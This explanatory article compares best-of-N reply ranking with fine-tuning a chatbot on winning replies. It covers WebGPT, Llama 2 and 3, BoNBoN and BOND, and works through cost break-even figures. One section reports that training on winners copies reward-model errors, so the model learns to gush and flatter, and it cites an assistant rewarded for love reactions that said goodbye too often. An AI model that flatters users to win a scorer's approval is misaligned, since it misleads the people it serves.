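Ranking leaves the language model unchanged, so it works even when another company owns the model and keeps its weights private. A team that finds its reward model favoring flattery can install a corrected one overnight. But the team must pay for N replies at every turn, and users can't watch the reply appear as it is written. Training is a one-time cost, and afterwards the chatbot writes one reply at the ordinary price and shows it word by word. Training can also move the replies much further from the reference model, to a divergence of about 10 nats, which best-of-N can't practically reach. OpenAI found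 that best-of-N is more efficient per nat when the divergence is small, but less compute-efficient when it is large.

### Best-of-64 against reinforcement learning

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The model, based on GPT-3, searched the web, quoted passages and wrote an answer that cited them. It first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same text-based browser. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and used it both to pick the best of 64 answers and to train the imitation model further by reinforcement learning.

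People preferred the best-of-64 answers to the imitation model's ordinary answers 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the imitation model's ordinary answers 58% of the time. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer best-of-64 to the reinforcement learning model in about 61% of direct comparisons.

Part of the ten-point difference probably comes from extra browsing. Each of the 64 attempts ran its own searches, so best-of-64 could draw on many more websites, and the reward model could then pick the attempt that had found the best information. A chatbot that answers the driving-test message from memory would not get this benefit. A cleaner test would generate all 64 answers from the same quoted passages.

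Nakano and colleagues suggest other reasons for the difference. Best-of-64 uses far more computation per answer, and reinforcement learning has settings that are hard to tune. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from the imitation model and best-of-N, which may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.

Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 ranking was hardly better than best-of-64 alone. Both methods optimise for the same reward model's scores, and reinforcement learning makes the answers less varied, which leaves less to choose from. Sparrow did best with both methods, perhaps because half of its candidates used different search results and so stayed varied.

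Tuning the sampling temperature and the amount of imitation training, a cheaper way to improve replies, also closed much of the gap that the team first saw between the imitation model and reinforcement learning. The efficient combinations of model size and number of candidates were 760 million parameters with best-of-4, 13 billion with best-of-16 and 175 billion with best-of-64. A team planning to draw 64 candidates from a small model should first find out what a larger model would cost.

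### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest way to train selection into a model is to use the winning replies as examples. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open models, describes this cycle:

1. Draw several replies to each prompt from the latest version of the largest chatbot, which has 70 billion parameters.
2. Score them and keep the best one.
3. Fine-tune the model on the winners by minimising −ln p(winner), which makes each token of a winning reply more probable.
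4. Repeat with the new version.

Meta also trained its smaller chatbots on the 70-billion-parameter model's winning replies. Ranking a small model's own candidates can't pass on a larger model's abilities. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept training on winning replies for Llama 3, usually choosing each from 10 to 30 candidates.

Fine-tuning can unintentionally damage a model's other abilities. One version of Llama 2's chatbot was trained only on the top-ranked replies from the version before it, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best replies from all earlier versions to the training data fixed the problem. Ranking can still choose a reply that rhymes badly, but it can't damage the model's ability to rhyme because it doesn't change the model.

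For the last version, Meta followed this fine-tuning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The model writes one reply per prompt, and PPO adjusts the model's weights according to the reward minus a KL penalty. Each update starts from the model the previous one produced. For the largest model, each update took about 330 seconds, so the 200 to 400 updates took about 18 to 37 hours.

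Fine-tuning on winners would reproduce best-of-N exactly with unlimited examples, but in practice it can fall far short. When Gui and colleagues fine-tuned their chatbot on the winners from pools of eight candidates, it improved only marginally. A winning reply alone gives little indication of why it won, since many of its words could as easily appear in a losing reply.

### Learning from the worst reply as well

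BoNBoN, the method that Gui and colleagues propose instead, trains on the best and worst candidates in each pool. It relies on an exact property of best-of-N, which raises the log-probability of the best candidate relative to the worst by an average of

T = (N − 1) × ( 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1) )

For N = 8, T is 18.1. The contrastive part of the loss measures how far the new model is from this target:

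( ln( p_new(best) / p_new(worst) ) − ln( p_ref(best) / p_ref(worst) ) − T )²

In the driving-test pool, N is 4 and T is 5.5. D has the highest reward and A the lowest, but D's log-probability is 27 below A's. The loss is zero once training narrows that gap to 21.5.

A model can also reach the target by making both replies less probable, provided that the worst one falls further. The lost probability then goes to other replies, and in the experiments it tended to go to very long ones. BoNBoN prevents this by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the winner:

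loss = 0.005 × fine-tuning loss + 0.995 × contrastive loss

The contrastive loss is a much smaller number, so these weights make the two parts count about equally.

In single-turn conversations, a BoNBoN model trained on pools of eight replies beat the reference model about 85% of the time, with little change in reply length. Best-of-8 itself should win 89% of the time, and an ordinary draw from the reference model 50%. Training therefore kept about nine-tenths of the gain, at least as scored by the reward model that picked the training examples.

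### Doubling N by repeated training

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train a model to match the whole distribution of best-of-N replies. Their objective, which the model should make as small as possible, is

(1 − β) × KL(best-of-N, model) + β × KL(model, best-of-N)

KL(best-of-N, model) is large when the model rarely writes the replies that best-of-N would send. Fine-tuning on winners reduces this divergence but can leave the model's replies too spread out. KL(model, best-of-N) is large when the model writes replies that best-of-N would seldom send. Training can reduce it by estimating the rank of each reply the model writes and rewarding high ranks, but this can leave the model with too little variety. In a summarisation test with N = 8, giving the two divergences equal weight (β = 0.5) reduced both and raised the average rank much more than fine-tuning on winners did.

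The method doesn't need large pools, because selection can build up over several rounds. If a model already writes best-of-2 replies, choosing the better of two of them gives a best-of-4 reply. Each further round doubles N, so ten perfect rounds would match best-of-1,024, and 16 would reach the 10 nats that are impractical to reach with live ranking.

The practical version draws only three replies per prompt, one from the model in training and two from a slowly updated copy. The better of the copy's two replies becomes a fine-tuning example. The model's own reply receives a penalty of ln 16 only if it scores below both of the copy's replies. A reply of median rank does so a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is (ln 16)/4, or ln 2. This matches the ideal reward for that rank, ln 0.5.

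With a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, BOND achieved higher rewards at a given divergence than a standard reinforcement learning method did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 chat models. Sessa and colleagues measured how closely BOND matched best-of-N by divergence, not win rate, so they report no figure comparable to BoNBoN's nine-tenths. Because N grows during training, developers need to monitor the true reward and stop when it peaks.

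### When training copies the scorer's errors

A model trained on the winning replies learns the reward model's mistakes along with its good judgements. D wins the driving-test pool because the reward model scores gushing too highly, and BoNBoN's target would make D about 245 times more probable relative to A. The trained model would probably gush in other conversations too, much as Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye too often when its developers rewarded love reactions.

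Such errors are also harder to remove after training. A team that ranks replies can replace the scorer, while a team that has trained its model must train it again, probably from an earlier version. The scorer may also become less reliable as training proceeds. Liu and colleagues point out that a trained model may write replies rare or absent in the scorer's data, so a scorer that was accurate on the original comparisons may misjudge them. With ranking, the candidates still come from the same model, although selection favours the unusual ones.

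Meta checked for this problem with a second reward model trained on public data, and saw no divergence between the two. But the Llama 2 chatbot's lead over ChatGPT was larger when Meta's own reward models judged the replies than when GPT-4 did.

Developers who train a model on winning replies and then keep ranking its outputs can easily select too aggressively for the reward model's score. Picking the best of 4 replies from a model that perfectly imitates best-of-8 is equivalent to best-of-32. If the true reward peaked at eight candidates, the team should stop ranking with that reward model once training is complete. It could still use a separate safety classifier to reject replies, since safety rules may need to change quickly.

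### When training becomes cheaper than best-of-8

The number of replies after which training is cheaper is

cost of training / (cost of a best-of-N reply − cost of an ordinary reply)

In the invented chat turn used earlier, a million replies cost $320 with best-of-8 and $80 without selection, so training saves $240 per million. Suppose the training costs are:

- $32 to write and score eight replies to each of 100,000 logged messages
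- $1,000 for computing time to train the model
- $1,000 for 1,000 human judgements comparing the trained model with best-of-8
- $4,000 for a week of an engineer's time

The total is $6,032, and training pays for itself after about 25 million replies. A service that sends a million replies a day would reach that number in less than a month, but one that sends 10,000 a day would need nearly seven years.

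The table shows how changing two of the assumptions affects the answer. If the trained model wins only 85% of comparisons with ordinary replies, as BoNBoN's did, the fair comparison is with best-of-6, which wins 86%. In the last row, the language model, the reward model and the training computation all cost ten times as much, while the human work costs the same.

| Comparison | Training cost | Saving per million replies | Replies to break even |
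|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | $6,032 | $240 | 25 million |
| Best-of-6 | $6,032 | $190 | 32 million |
| Best-of-8, with computing ten times as expensive | $15,320 | $2,400 | 6.4 million |

If the team revises its scorer every month and trains the model again each time, training is cheaper than best-of-8 only above 25 million replies a month. A small service, or one whose scorer is still changing, should therefore rank candidates for each reply. A large service with a stable scorer has good reason to train. Its users may care less about the money saved than about seeing the first word after 0.1 seconds instead of about 1.6.

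### Where developers still select at reply time

According to Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, Gemini drafts several versions of a reply in ordinary chat, checks each against safety guidelines, ranks those that pass by quality and shows the user the highest-scoring version or versions. LaMDA followed the same order. But Google last updated the page in July 2024, so it isn't evidence of what the app does now. An undated Google help page explains how to view Gemini's other drafts for some prompts, but not how the app chooses between them.

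Anthropic has used selection in benchmark tests, but the two results below don't show that selection takes place when people chat with Claude. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports a score of 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using a learned scoring model and as much computation as 256 separate samples. Anthropic said this kind of parallel sampling was not available in the version of Claude it had just released. In September 2025, R&D World described a similar procedure for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic discarded code changes that failed existing tests and had an internal scoring model choose among the rest. This gave a coding score of 82%, compared with 77.2% for a single run.

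OpenAI sells high-compute versions of its models, but its descriptions leave the method unclear. VentureBeat reported at the launch of GPT-5 that the Pro version used parallel computation when answering. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5 pro* attributes the better answers to "more compute to think harder" and warns that some requests take several minutes. Either description would fit a system that picks one of several answers or one that combines them. Arcade, a software company, describes the "ultra" setting of the later GPT-5.6 as dividing a task among several agents and merging their work, which isn't best-of-N. In September 2026, 9to5Mac reported that subscribers to three of OpenAI's more expensive plans would get GPT-6 Astra Pro, but a Pro version doesn't necessarily rank complete replies.
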